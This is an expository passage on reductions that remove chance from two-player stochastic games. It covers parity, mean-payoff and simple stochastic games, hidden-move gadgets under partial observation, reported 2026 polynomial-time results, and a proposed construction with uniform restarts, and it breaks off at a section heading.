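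The argument applies only to objectives that a play either meets or fails to meet. If the players compete over an average payoff, a loop of two moves with rewards 0 and 1 has value 1/2 without any randomness.

### One question at a time

The 0-or-1 argument rules out every reduction that keeps the value of each state, and so every threshold-preserving one, but still allows a reduction for a single yes-or-no question. For example, if the question is whether a state s has value at least 1/2, one could build a deterministic game with a state s′ that has value 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The coin toss would then correspond to a state with value 1. Asking about 2/3 might require a different game.

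Such a reduction trivially exists, because the question is in P and the reduction can answer it and then output one of two fixed games. A reduction that does not solve the game first would be more informative, and one has been known since 2003 for the question of whether player 1 can win with probability 1.

### A gadget for winning with probability 1

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Marcin Jurdziński and Thomas Henzinger introduced the gadget in *Simple stochastic parity games* (2003). It relies on the fact that if play visits a chance state infinitely often, then with probability 1 it takes each possible move from there infinitely often. So neither player can count on favorable draws there forever. But any finite run of favorable draws has positive probability, and one such run can be enough for player 2 to keep player 1's probability of winning below 1.

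The gadget lets the players choose the outcome of a chance move, but the player who chooses must let play pass through a number that favours the opponent. Doing this only finitely often does not hurt that player, because only numbers that recur forever affect the result.

Let s be a chance state with number p. The gadget replaces the draw at s with these steps:

1. Player 2 names an even number 2k between 0 and p + 1.
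2. If he names 0, play passes through a state with number 0. Otherwise player 1 answers with 2k − 1 or 2k, and play passes through a state with that number.
3. If the number is odd, player 1 picks the next state from the successors of s. If it is even, player 2 picks.

The states in which the players name and answer have number p themselves. For p = 1 and for p = 2, the options are the same:

| He names | She answers | Play passes through | Who picks the successor |
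| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nothing | 0 | player 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | player 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | player 2 |

Suppose s has number 1 and leads to a permanent winning state g with probability 1/3 and back to s with probability 2/3. Player 1 reaches g with probability 1. In the new game, player 2 can name 0 and send play back to s, but if he always does this, he loses because 0 recurs forever. If he ever names 2, player 1 answers 1 and moves to g. So player 1 wins the new game as well.

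Now suppose s leads to g with probability 99/100 and to a permanent losing state with probability 1/100. Player 2 wins the new game by naming 0 once and moving to the losing state, since passing through 0 a single time does him no harm. This is the right answer to whether player 1 can win the original game with probability 1, which she cannot. But the value has fallen from 99/100 to 0, because the gadget uses only the list of possible successors and not their probabilities.

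### Why the gadget gives the right answer

Suppose player 1 wins the new game with a memoryless strategy and makes the same moves in the original. If this did not win with probability 1, player 2 would have a memoryless strategy that, with positive probability, brings play into a set C of states where it stays forever and keeps visiting every state. The smallest number in C would be odd, say 2r − 1. He could then win the new game by first naming 0 at chance states to steer play into C, which takes finitely many turns. At every chance state inside C, he names 2r, which the rules allow because all the numbers in C are at least 2r − 1. If she answers 2r − 1, play passes through that number. If she answers 2r, he picks a successor on a shortest route to a state with number 2r − 1. In both cases, 2r − 1 recurs and nothing smaller does, so he wins, which contradicts the assumption.

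Now suppose player 2 wins the new game with a memoryless strategy. No play against this strategy contains 0 infinitely often, so he names 0 only finitely many times. In the original game, the draws at those chance states produce the successors he needs with positive probability. At the other chance states he names some 2k ≥ 2, which lets player 1 pick any successor, so player 2's strategy wins whichever successor is drawn.

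Suppose play in the original game then settled into a set whose smallest number is even, say 2r. Player 1 could use that set to win the new game. Whenever player 2 names a number above 2r, she answers with the odd number just below it, which is still above 2r, and moves toward a state with number 2r. Whenever he names 2r or less, she repeats his number. The smallest recurring number is then even, contradicting the assumption that player 2 wins. So player 2 prevents her from winning the original game with probability 1.

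A chance state with number p becomes 3⌊(p + 1)/2⌋ + 3 states, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so a state with number 1 or 2 becomes six. The new game is therefore polynomial in size. Swapping the players' roles gives a reduction for positive winning, because player 1 can win with positive probability exactly when player 2 cannot win with probability 1. Berthon and colleagues describe how the solver GIST uses this approach to turn questions about winning with probability 1 into deterministic parity games. A version of the gadget for partial observation also exists.

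### Turning payoffs into chance

To compute the values themselves, researchers used reductions that keep chance and simplify everything else. These reductions end in simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon studied in a 1992 paper. In these turn-based games with full observation, player 1 tries to reach a target and every chance state is a fair coin toss.

The argument goes through two kinds of payoff game, in which player 2 pays player 1 a reward at every move. In a mean-payoff game, the players compete over the long-run average reward. In a discounted game, they compete over r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the reward of move i and the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved in 2009 that simple stochastic games, stochastic mean-payoff games and stochastic discounted games are equally hard to solve, up to polynomial factors. Gurvich and Miltersen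 (2019) give a short three-step proof of the equivalence in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*.

The first step rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and replaces discounting with a chance of stopping. After a move with reward r, the new game continues with probability β, goes to the target with probability (1 − β)r, and goes to a losing state with probability (1 − β)(1 − r). For β = 0.9 and r = 0.3, these probabilities are 0.9, 0.03 and 0.07. A pair of strategies that earns a discounted total of h in the old game reaches the target with probability (1 − β)h in the new one, so the same strategies are optimal in both games. Replacing the unequal probabilities with fair coins then gives a simple stochastic game.

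In *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, Zwick and Paterson had already reduced mean-payoff games to simple stochastic games in this way, adding chance to games that had none.

The second step turns average payoffs into discounted ones by choosing β very close to 1. With n states and all numerators and denominators at most M, Gurvich and Miltersen show that it is enough to take

β = 1 − 1 / ((n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²)).

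Once the players fix memoryless strategies, the discounted payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in 1 − β. Comparing two pairs of strategies therefore requires only the sign of a polynomial in 1 − β with integer coefficients. If 1 − β is much smaller than the inverse of every coefficient, the lowest non-zero term determines the sign, so moving β closer to 1 changes no comparison. For n = 10 and M = 10, 1 − β is about 10^−220, which takes only about 730 binary digits to write down, so the reduction is still polynomial.

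The third step goes back from simple stochastic games to mean-payoff games. It gives the target a loop with reward 1 and every other move reward 0. A play then has average reward 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so the expected average reward is the probability of reaching the target.

This last game uses only fair coins and the rewards 0 and 1. Restricting the rewards and probabilities to small numbers therefore does not make stochastic mean-payoff games easier, up to polynomial factors. Small rewards do help when there is no chance, because Zwick and Paterson's algorithm solves deterministic mean-payoff games in time polynomial in the magnitude of the rewards. Gurvich and Miltersen found this contrast slightly surprising, and before 2026 it was a good reason to think that chance made these games harder.

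### Parity objectives without the numbers

Deterministic parity games also reduce to payoff games. Jurdziński showed in 1998 how to replace each number with a reward large enough to outweigh the rewards for all higher numbers together. In a game with ten states and the numbers 0 to 3, the rewards 1000, −100, 10 and −1 are enough. Two memoryless strategies lead to a cycle of at most ten states. If the smallest number on the cycle is 1, the total reward is at most −100 + 9 × 10 = −10, so the average is negative and player 1 loses, as she does in the parity game. If the smallest number is 2, the total is at least 10 − 9 = 1 and she wins.

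Chatterjee and Henzinger extended this to stochastic parity games in 2008, which gave a reduction to simple stochastic games through mean-payoff and discounted games. Berthon and colleagues found a direct reduction. They remove the states' numbers and add two states that play never leaves, one winning and one losing. Each move into a state that had an even number gets a small chance of going to the winning state instead, and each move into a state that had an odd number gets a small chance of going to the losing state. These chances are larger for smaller numbers.

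Suppose play alternates between a state with number 1 and a state with number 2. Player 1 loses, since the smallest recurring number is 1. In the new game, a move into the first state ends in a loss with probability 1/100, and a move into the second ends in a win with probability 1/10,000. Player 1 now wins with probability about 0.01 rather than 0, so the new game only approximates the original values. Berthon and colleagues prove that if the chances are small enough and far enough apart, every optimal strategy in the new game is also optimal in the original. One can therefore solve the new game and compute the exact value of its optimal memoryless strategies in the original.

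The win and loss probabilities have to be very far apart because the original game may contain chance moves of its own. If these make play pass through number 2 a million times for every visit to number 1, the win probability of 1/10,000 would outweigh the loss probability of 1/100, and the new game would favour the wrong player. Visits to the smaller number can be exponentially rare, so the reduction needs exponentially small probabilities, though these still have polynomially many digits. Berthon and colleagues think this makes the reduction unlikely to be very efficient in practice. Its main use is to let any efficient solver for simple stochastic games also solve stochastic parity games.

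### Quasipolynomial algorithms in autumn 2026

These reductions showed that many problems were equally hard or could be ranked by difficulty, but for decades nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Cristian Calude and colleagues found the first quasipolynomial algorithm for deterministic parity games in 2017. For deterministic mean-payoff games and simple stochastic games, the fastest general algorithms were randomised and subexponential, which is slower than quasipolynomial. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, July 2026) improved the subexponential bound further.

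OpenAI closed the gap in the autumn with two manuscripts. The first, dated September 25 and cited in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026), gives a quasipolynomial algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games. The second, dated October 5, covers turn-based games with chance. Lu and colleagues report that its algorithm finds every state whose mean-payoff value is at least 0, using 2^O((log(L+2))²) bit operations, where L is the input length. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a family of papers on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games in its catalogue of the company's October release. Fortnow wrote that the release contained 722 manuscripts.

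An algorithm that compares mean-payoff values with 0 can also decide threshold questions about reachability. To test whether player 1 can reach a target with probability at least 3/4, we can give the target a loop with reward 1 and every other move reward −3. If she reaches the target with probability P, the expected average reward is P − 3(1 − P) = 4P − 3, which is at least 0 exactly when P ≥ 3/4. The October manuscript therefore also covers simple stochastic games and, through the earlier reductions, stochastic parity games.

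### A polynomial algorithm for games without chance

In November, Lu and colleagues solved deterministic discounted games in polynomial time. Their algorithm keeps one memoryless strategy for each player. Fixing player 1's strategy leaves a game with one decision-maker, which is easy to solve. The solution gives L, the payoff that this strategy guarantees player 1. Fixing player 2's strategy similarly gives U, the most that player 1 can get against it. The game's value lies between L and U at every state.

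Each round takes the midpoints between L and U and solves an auxiliary problem to find where either player can do better. The players change their moves only there. Lu and colleagues prove that each round at least halves the largest gap between L and U.

The gap reaches 0 after polynomially many rounds, at which point both strategies are optimal. Halving alone does not guarantee this, but the gap is always the difference between two payoffs of memoryless strategies, and each such payoff is a sum of a few terms from a fixed list of polynomial length. Lu and colleagues show that all possible non-zero gaps therefore lie in polynomially many ranges, and that a number that halves every round leaves each range after polynomially many rounds.

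The bound does not depend on how large the rewards are or how close β is to 1, so the algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the graph. Since β may be as close to 1 as necessary, the same method solves deterministic mean-payoff games. Jurdziński's rewards then give a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic parity games, a problem that *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still called open in October. The 2003 gadget extends the result to stochastic parity games that player 1 wants to win with probability 1.

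### Removing chance by solving many games

Lu and colleagues also treat games with k chance states, removing the chance states one at a time. They replace a chance state with a final payoff x, rather than with a gadget, and use the solver for games with one fewer chance state to find the correct x.

Suppose a chance state c leads with probability 1/3 each to a payoff of 1, a payoff of 0, and a state a. At a, player 1 either returns to c or takes a payoff of 0.4. We leave out discounting to keep the numbers simple. If c is worth x, then a is worth the larger of x and 0.4. To find out which is larger, we try x = 0.4. The average over the three successors of c is then (1 + 0 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.467, which is more than 0.4. The true x must therefore be larger than 0.4, so player 1 should return to c. Then x = (1 + 0 + x)/3, which gives x = 1/2.

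The general algorithm runs the simpler solver with x as an unknown. Whenever the solver must compare two expressions that contain x, the algorithm finds the number at which they are equal, solves the game with that number in place of x, and checks whether the average over the successors is higher or lower than the number. The difference between that average and x falls steadily as x grows, so its sign shows whether the true x is above or below the number tested.

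With one chance state, the method solves polynomially many deterministic games and recovers the exact value. This is consistent with the 0-or-1 argument, because the deterministic games have payoffs and none of them has to replace the original game on its own. Each further chance state roughly squares the running time, so the bound for a graph of size N with k chance states is N^O(2^k). This is polynomial for fixed k, but with ten chance states the exponent is a constant times 1,024.

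### Any number of chance states

For games with many chance states, a lemma in the same paper gives a better bound. In a simple stochastic game, the value of a state is the largest of its successors' values if the state belongs to player 1, the smallest if it belongs to player 2, and the average if it belongs to chance. Suppose the game also stops before every step with a small probability γ, in which case player 1 loses. Let F be the map that takes a list of numbers, one per state, and recomputes each one by these rules. If two lists differ by at most D in every entry, the recomputed lists differ by at most (1 − γ)D. F therefore has exactly one fixed point, the list of values of the game with stopping.

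With a single entry, one could find the fixed point by bisection, because F always moves the entry in the direction of the fixed point. With several entries, F can move some of them in the wrong direction. Suppose γ = 0.1, the fixed point is (0, 0), and the current guess is (0.1, 0.8). F may raise the first entry to 0.7, although its true value is 0, but it must lower the second entry to 0.72 or less. In general, F moves the entry furthest from its true value in the right direction, but which entry that is isn't known in advance.

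Lu and colleagues solve this problem with a search procedure from a third OpenAI manuscript, *Strongly polynomial linear programming*, dated November 24, 2026. The procedure keeps a weighted pool of guesses about the misplaced entries and their true values. After each query, it moves weight towards the guesses that fit the answers. The pool is exponentially large, so the procedure groups guesses that have behaved alike instead of listing them one by one. For d entries, it needs at most about d^60 queries, times a factor that grows with the number of digits of accuracy, which is polynomial but impractical for large games.

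The running time also grows only polynomially with the number of digits in γ, so γ can be exponentially small. The values with stopping are then close enough to the original values to determine them exactly, because the original values are fractions whose denominators have polynomially many digits. Simple stochastic games are therefore in P. Soleymani and Farina had used the same kind of fixed point for their quasipolynomial bound. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information among that month's results.

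The table traces the consequences through the reductions.

| Problem | Best general bound before September 2026 | Why it is now in P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deterministic mean-payoff games | randomised subexponential | the halving algorithm, with β close to 1 |
| deterministic parity games | quasipolynomial | Jurdziński's reduction to mean-payoff games |
| stochastic parity games: can she win with probability 1? | quasipolynomial | the 2003 gadget, then a deterministic parity game |
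| simple stochastic games | randomised subexponential | the fixed-point search |
| stochastic parity games: what is the value? | randomised subexponential | the direct reduction to simple stochastic games |

The last two bounds count bit operations, so they depend on the length of the numbers in the game. The strongly polynomial bound of Lu and colleagues still requires a fixed number of chance states.

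*The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) noted in October that no polynomial-time reduction from mean-payoff games to parity games was known. There is now one that solves the mean-payoff game in polynomial time and outputs a parity game with the same winner. The 0-or-1 argument is unaffected, because a faster algorithm does not change which values a deterministic game can have.

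## Partial observation: the published exponential reduction

In a turn-based game where both players see everything, nothing can replace a fair coin toss between a win and a loss, but hiding a single move makes a replacement possible. Player 2 hides a coin under his hand with either side up, and player 1 calls heads or tails. If either player chooses heads and tails with equal probability, the call is right with probability 1/2. Chatterjee and colleagues extend this to n outcomes and use it to remove chance from two-player games with partial observation, whether the players take turns or move at once. The resulting game can be exponentially larger because of the step that prepares the probabilities. The hidden move itself adds little to the size.

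### The hidden-move gadget

Suppose that player 2 sees every state and player 1 has a partial view. As in the reduction for simultaneous moves, each chance state s has a list of n equally likely successors. In the new game, s belongs to player 2, and the draw becomes two moves:

1. Player 2 picks a number i from 0 to n − 1, and play moves to a new state (s, i).
2. Player 1 picks a number j from the same range, and play moves to the successor numbered (i + j) mod n.

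Player 1 gets the same observation in every state (s, i) as in s, so she doesn't know i when she picks j.

In the coin game with opaque boxes, once player 2 has aimed left, the coin lands in the left box (state u) with probability 2/3 and in the right box (state v) with probability 1/3. The list is u, u, v, and n = 3:

| | She picks 0 | She picks 1 | She picks 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He picked 0 | u | u | v |
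| He picked 1 | u | v | u |
| He picked 2 | v | u | u |

Each row and each column contains v once, so either player can force the odds of 2/3 and 1/3 by choosing evenly.

She moves second and could choose the outcome if she saw the row, but his choice of i does not appear in her record. Her strategy must use the same probabilities after any histories that give her the same record, so she chooses j with the same probabilities in every row. He moves first, so he can't react to j either. Neither player knows more about the other's number than if they had chosen simultaneously.

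Not mixing can only hurt a player. Suppose she always picks j = 0 and then opens the left box. He can aim left and pick 2, which always puts the coin in the right box, so she never wins. In the original game, always opening the left box wins at least 1/3 of the time. She can recover this guarantee by picking j uniformly at random before opening the left box.

With partial observation, he has a further reason to mix, which is to keep the outcome hidden from player 1. She can't see which box the coin is in, but she remembers j. Suppose he always aims left and always picks i = 0. She can then pick j = 0, knowing that the coin will be in the left box, and win every time, whereas knowing only his aim would let her win with probability 2/3. If he instead picks each value of i with equal probability, the coin is in the left box with probability 2/3 whatever j is, so remembering j doesn't help her.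 With this addition, the threshold proof for simultaneous moves carries over.

If player 1 has the full view instead, the players swap roles. If neither player has the full view, both get the same observation in (s, i) as in s. Player 2 remembers i because it was his own action, but learns nothing new about s.

The formal model offers every action in every state, so a player can pick a number where an ordinary action belongs, or the reverse. Chatterjee and colleagues send play to an extra sink state after certain misplaced actions. Taken literally, this rule would let player 2 win by choosing a misplaced action at a chance state, because a play that stays in the sink never meets player 1's objective. Treating every misplaced action as some fixed legal action avoids the problem.

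### How a fair-coin draw leaks information

With full observation, fair coin tosses with restarts make long lists of successors unnecessary. Zwick and Paterson (1996) connect every unused branch of their coin-toss network back to the start. *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (2022) uses a similar gadget and notes that the probabilities are exact when a whole visit to the gadget is treated as a single transition. But a player with partial observation receives an observation at every step, so she can count the steps in each visit.

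Some leaks of this kind are easy to close with an idle step. For probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, two tosses are enough. Two zeros lead to the first outcome, and every other result leads to the second. If the first toss is a 1, the second outcome is already certain. Moving on immediately would reveal that outcome, so the gadget needs an idle step in place of the second toss.

Restarts are harder to hide. No fixed number of fair coin tosses gives a probability of 1/3, because 3 does not divide any power of two. A fair-coin draw with these odds must therefore sometimes start again, so its length has no upper limit and idle steps cannot make all draws equally long.

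Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with two chance states, s₁ and s₂, that look the same to player 1. The transition probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4 from s₁, and 1/3 and 2/3 from s₂. A draw from s₁ always takes two tosses. A draw from s₂ takes more than two tosses with probability 1/4, and then player 1 knows that play was in s₂.

This knowledge can change the value. Suppose player 2 secretly sends play to s₁ or s₂, the draw takes place, and all four possible successors look the same to player 1. She then wins if she correctly names the state the draw started from. In the original game, she can only guess, so the value is 1/2.

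With fair coins, she should answer s₂ after any restart. If there was no restart, let x be the probability that she answers s₁. She then wins with these probabilities:

- x if he chose s₁;
- 1/4 + (3/4)(1 − x) if he chose s₂.

The two are equal when x = 4/7, which guarantees her 4/7. He can prevent her from getting more by choosing s₁ with probability 3/7. Replacing the original draws with fair coins therefore raises the value from 1/2 to 4/7.

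The error grows with repetition. If play goes through ten draws from the same hidden state before she answers, play from s₂ avoids a restart in all ten with probability (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.056. The same calculation then gives a value of 1/(1 + 0.056) ≈ 0.947, while the value of the original game is still 1/2. If she can wait as long as she likes before answering, the value with fair coins is 1.

### The same problem with clocks

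Information can leak in a similar way when a game is played in real time. Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015), in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*, describe a game in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she was first and receives 1 if she is right. Under the rules, neither player can tell whether she was first, so each expects 1/2. But if the organiser asks one player at time 1 and the other at time 2, a player with a clock can tell.

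No timetable can fix this completely. For the time of the question to reveal nothing, a player must face the same distribution of times whether she goes first or second. When player 1 goes first, player 2's question comes at least one time unit later, so player 2's average time must be at least one unit later than player 1's. When player 2 goes first, player 1's average must be the later one, which is impossible if neither average depends on the order.

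The organiser can approximately hide the order by drawing a starting time i at random between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of time slots. The first player gets her question at time i, and the other gets hers at i + 1. A player can infer the order only if her question comes in the first or last slot. With probability (N − 3)/(N − 1), which is 98% for N = 101, neither player learns anything about the order.

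Jakobsen and colleagues show that every finite game has approximate timings of this kind, although some would take too long to be physically possible. They also show that if the timing information differs by at most ε between any two situations that a player should not be able to distinguish, and she makes at most m decisions, she can gain at most mε from it when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This bound does not help with stochastic games with infinite plays, where m has no limit and small leaks can add up, as they do over the ten draws. A threshold-preserving reduction cannot allow even one leak that changes the value.

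One could instead forbid strategies that depend on how long an observation lasts. *The Complexity of Synthesis from Probabilistic Components* (2015) studies strategies restricted in this way for designing systems from probabilistic parts. It reduces finding them to finding ordinary observation-based strategies in a modified game, where the current observation can repeat any number of times. But in the games considered here, player 1 may count steps, so the restriction would change the original game too.

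### One denominator for the whole game

Chatterjee and colleagues avoid restarts by splitting every draw in the game into the same number n of equally likely outcomes. They take n to be the smallest number for which every transition probability is a multiple of 1/n. This is the least common multiple of the denominators once all fractions are in lowest terms. For s₁ and s₂, the denominators are 4 and 3, so n = 12:

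| Chance state | Original odds | List of 12 successors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ | 1/4 and 3/4 | 3 copies of the first, 9 of the second |
| s₂ | 1/3 and 2/3 | 4 copies of the first, 8 of the second |

Every draw now takes two moves, one by each player. The separation step adds a third, so each round of the original game takes exactly three steps in the new one, and player 1 learns nothing by counting steps.

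Lists of different lengths would also keep the number of steps constant. A list of four for s₁ and one of three for s₂ would each need only two moves. But player 1 doesn't know which list she is using, so she must choose j with the same probabilities in both states, and no way of choosing j from a short range picks evenly from both lists.

Suppose she picks evenly from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and play is in s₂, whose list holds the first outcome once and the second twice. Dividing j by 3 leaves remainder 0 with probability 1/2, since both 0 and 3 give it, and remainders 1 and 2 with probability 1/4 each. Player 2 can then choose i to make the probability of the first outcome either 1/2 or 1/4, when it should be 1/3. If she picks evenly from 0, 1 and 2 instead, the draw in s₂ is correct, but in s₁ he can pick i = 1, which makes the sum 1, 2 or 3, so the first outcome, numbered 0, never occurs. Picking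 evenly from twelve numbers works in both states, because every remainder after division by 3 or by 4 is then equally likely.

This argument applies only to chance states that a player cannot tell apart. Those that look different to her could use separate denominators, which would make the reduced game smaller in some cases. The worst case would stay the same, because all the chance states may share one observation.

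### How fast the denominator grows

The gadget replaces each chance state with one state of player 2 and n hidden states of player 1, each with n possible moves. Each replacement therefore needs about n² transitions. This is not a problem for n = 12, but n can be far larger.

A single outcome with probability 1/1,000,000 makes n at least a million. n can also become large when all the denominators are small. If a game has k chance states with two outcomes each, and their denominators are the first k primes, the least common multiple is the product of those primes. The last column shows how many coin states the fair-coin construction needs for the same draws if both players see everything.

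| Chance states | Largest denominator | n | Hidden states | Fair-coin states, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 90 | 14 |
| 5 | 11 | 2,310 | 11,550 | 28 |
| 10 | 29 | 6,469,693,230 | 64,696,932,300 | 76 |

In the game with ten chance states, even the fair coin toss needs a list of more than six billion entries, with 3,234,846,615 copies of each outcome. Adding a single draw whose denominator does not divide n enlarges the gadgets for all the others. For example, adding a probability of 1/3 to a game with n = 100 raises n to 300 and triples every existing list.

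The growth is at most singly exponential. The number n is at most the product of all the denominators, so it has at most as many binary digits as the denominators have in total. The ten primes come close to this limit, since they have 38 binary digits in total and n has 33. For an original game of size m, n is at most 2^m and n² is at most 2^(2m).

The reduction produces a much smaller game if the probabilities have a small common denominator. If they are all whole percentages, for example, n is at most 100 however many chance states there are, and the new game is only polynomially larger than the original. Chatterjee and colleagues write that the worst-case growth is necessary to give all chance states the same number of successors. This leaves open whether a different construction could avoid the growth.

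### The published costs

Chatterjee and colleagues state two theorems that reduce stochastic games to deterministic ones and preserve every threshold. Theorem 4 uses simultaneous choices at the former chance states and leaves the kind of observation unchanged. Theorem 5 uses hidden moves and leaves the order of moves unchanged, but a game with full observation becomes one-sided.

| Original game with chance | Result of Theorem 4 | Result of Theorem 5 | Cost of either |
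| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| full observation, turn-based | full observation, simultaneous | one-sided, turn-based | polynomial |
| full observation, simultaneous | full observation, simultaneous | one-sided, simultaneous | polynomial |
| one-sided, turn-based | one-sided, simultaneous | one-sided, turn-based | exponential |
| one-sided, simultaneous | one-sided, simultaneous | one-sided, simultaneous | exponential |
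| two-sided, turn-based | two-sided, simultaneous | two-sided, turn-based | exponential |
| two-sided, simultaneous | two-sided, simultaneous | two-sided, simultaneous | exponential |

The reduction's running time depends on what the players see in the original game. Replacing the draws with either gadget takes time polynomial in n and in the size of the game, so the only exponential step is giving all draws a common denominator. Games with full observation don't need that step.

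A turn-based stochastic game with full observation can therefore be reduced in polynomial time to a one-sided turn-based game without chance. The timing leak does no harm here, even though player 1 has only a partial view in the new game. The reduction breaks the draws into fair coin tosses while both players still see everything, and only then replaces each toss with the hidden-move gadget for n = 2. The gadget hides only player 2's current choice of 0 or 1 from player 1, so she always knows which coin state she is in, and a delay reveals nothing new about it.

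For the draw with probability 1/1,000,000, the construction needs at most 40 coin states. It replaces each with one state of player 2 and two hidden states of player 1, so 120 states are enough, whereas the direct gadget would have needed a million hidden states.

In the 2010 conference version of *Randomness for Free*, Chatterjee and colleagues gave exponential time for the hidden-move reduction from all six classes, and polynomial time only for simultaneous moves with full observation. The December 2015 journal version gives polynomial time for both reductions when the original game has full observation.

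In the polynomial reduction, hiding one bit from player 1 for one step is enough to replace chance and reproduce every value of a turn-based stochastic game. If the two outcomes of the toss differ, she can work out the bit as soon as she sees where play went.

However, the reduction is a poor way to solve turn-based stochastic games, because it turns them into one-sided games. Chatterjee and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether player 1 can reach a target with probability at least 3/4 in the original games, but Lu and colleagues found one in November 2026. The same question is undecidable for one-sided games in general. The games that the reduction produces are easy only because their hidden information is short-lived, and an algorithm for them would have to exploit this.

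### Replacing simultaneous moves with hidden ones

Hidden moves can also replace simultaneous choices. If one player chooses her action first and her opponent then chooses his without seeing it, the order makes no difference. Chatterjee and colleagues use this idea in their polynomial reduction from simultaneous-move to turn-based games with partial observation. This reduction is another addition to the journal version.

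Suppose player 1 sees every state and player 2 has a partial view. The construction splits each round into two steps:

1. In state s, player 1 picks an action a, and play moves to a new state (s, a).
2. Player 2, who gets the same observation in (s, a) as in s, picks an action b. The next state then follows the original distribution δ(s, a, b).

The player with the full view has to move first, because moving second would let that player see the opponent's choice in the new state. In a two-sided game, either player can move first, because the construction can give both players the same observation in (s, a) as in s.

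The new game has |S| × |A₁| additional states. It keeps the original chance moves, so it needs no common denominator. Neither player can do better than in the original game, because moving first gives Player 1 no information about b, and Player 2 doesn't know a.

With full observation, no such reduction is possible, because simultaneous-move games can have irrational values, while turn-based games with rational probabilities always have rational ones. Hiding one player's moves removes this obstacle. Oliu-Barton's game, which has an irrational value of about 0.715, has four states once a matching game replaces its coin toss. To avoid simultaneous moves, player 1 can tell a referee her choice before player 2 makes his. This adds three hidden states for the main decision and two for the matching game. The resulting game has nine states (leaving out idle moves after a win or a loss), no chance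 and no simultaneous moves, and it has the same value as the original.

The same two steps work for every simultaneous-move game with full observation. Theorem 4 first removes chance in polynomial time. The resulting simultaneous-move game is also one-sided, since that class includes games with full observation. Hiding moves then makes the game turn-based, again in polynomial time. Together, the steps reduce every full-observation game, including those with both chance and simultaneous moves, to a one-sided turn-based game without chance in polynomial time. If the original game has partial observation, removing simultaneous moves is still polynomial, and the reduction is exponential only because of the common denominator needed to remove chance.

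## Whether partial observation forces the exponential cost

Partial observation does not force the reduction to be exponential. The published reduction grows exponentially because it lists n equally likely outcomes for every draw. Hidden coin tosses can produce the same odds in a game of polynomial size, provided that every draw in the game restarts with the same probability. Nobody seems to have published this construction, so the full argument follows.

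### An upper bound on one construction

The exponential growth is an upper bound for one particular reduction. A lower bound would have to cover every reduction, for example by giving games of size m for which every deterministic game with the same thresholds has exponentially many states. Chatterjee and colleagues don't prove such a bound. Their remark that the growth is necessary applies only if all chance states must have the same number of successors, and a draw need not happen in a single step.

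The closest published polynomial reduction for these games is in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014). It adds a third player who helps player 1, and it preserves only whether player 1 can win with probability 1, or with positive probability, using finite memory, not the values of the game.

### Several small draws instead of one large one

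In the game whose ten chance states have the first ten primes as denominators, n is 6,469,693,230. We can avoid the long lists by letting every chance state make ten hidden draws, with 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 29 outcomes. A chance state with denominator 7 uses only the draw with seven outcomes. Every chance state takes the same twenty moves, with the same actions available at each, so player 1 can't tell which draw counted.

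A draw with p outcomes needs p + 1 states, so the ten draws need 139 states. After the relevant draw, the state must also record which of two successors the draw selected, which at most doubles the total to 278. The published gadget needs more than six billion states for each chance state.

This works whenever all the prime factors of n are small. It fails for a probability of 1/1,000,003, because 1,000,003 is prime. The number of equally likely outcomes from a fixed number of small draws is a product of small factors, so a large prime cannot divide it. Some attempts then have to start again, and the restarts must not reveal any information.

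### Restarts that reveal nothing

Fair coins leaked information in the earlier example because draws from s₁ never restarted and draws from s₂ sometimes did. The remedy is to make all draws restart equally often. Let k be the smallest whole number with 2^k ≥ n. Once the separation step has isolated the random draws, each chance state works as follows:

1. The players toss k fair coins, using the hidden-move gadget with two actions each, and the results form a binary number N between 0 and 2^k − 1.
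2. If N < n, play moves to a successor. The numbers from 0 to n − 1 are split into consecutive intervals, one per successor, and a successor with probability p gets pn of them.
3. If N ≥ n, all k tosses start again.

For s₁, with odds of 1/4 and 3/4, and s₂, with odds of 1/3 and 2/3, we have n = 12 and k = 4:

| Chance state | First outcome | Second outcome | Start again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
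| s₁ | 0 to 2 | 3 to 11 | 12 to 15 |
| s₂ | 0 to 3 | 4 to 11 | 12 to 15 |

An attempt succeeds with probability 12/16 = 3/4 in both states, so the first outcome has the correct probabilities of (3/16)/(3/4) = 1/4 from s₁ and (4/16)/(3/4) = 1/3 from s₂. In the game where player 1 had to name the state the draw came from, fair coins had raised the value from 1/2 to 4/7. Now she sees a restart with probability 1/4 whichever state player 2 chose, so she can only guess, even if the draw is repeated, and the value is 1/2 again.

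The players must make all k tosses even when the result is already certain. From s₂, the first two tosses settle the result: 00 gives the first outcome, 01 and 10 give the second, and 11 means a restart. But from s₁, 0010 and 0011 lead to different outcomes, so if the draw stopped as soon as the result was certain, its length would again give information about the state. For the same reason, moves with only one possible result must also use all k tosses, with all n numbers leading to the same successor.

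Both players also need to know how far the draw has progressed, so each observation includes the number of the current toss and whose turn it is. Without these labels, a player who gets the same observation before and after a draw wouldn't know whether the draw was over, and so whether to choose a bit or an ordinary action. A player with a partial view still doesn't see the results of the tosses.

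### How large the new game is

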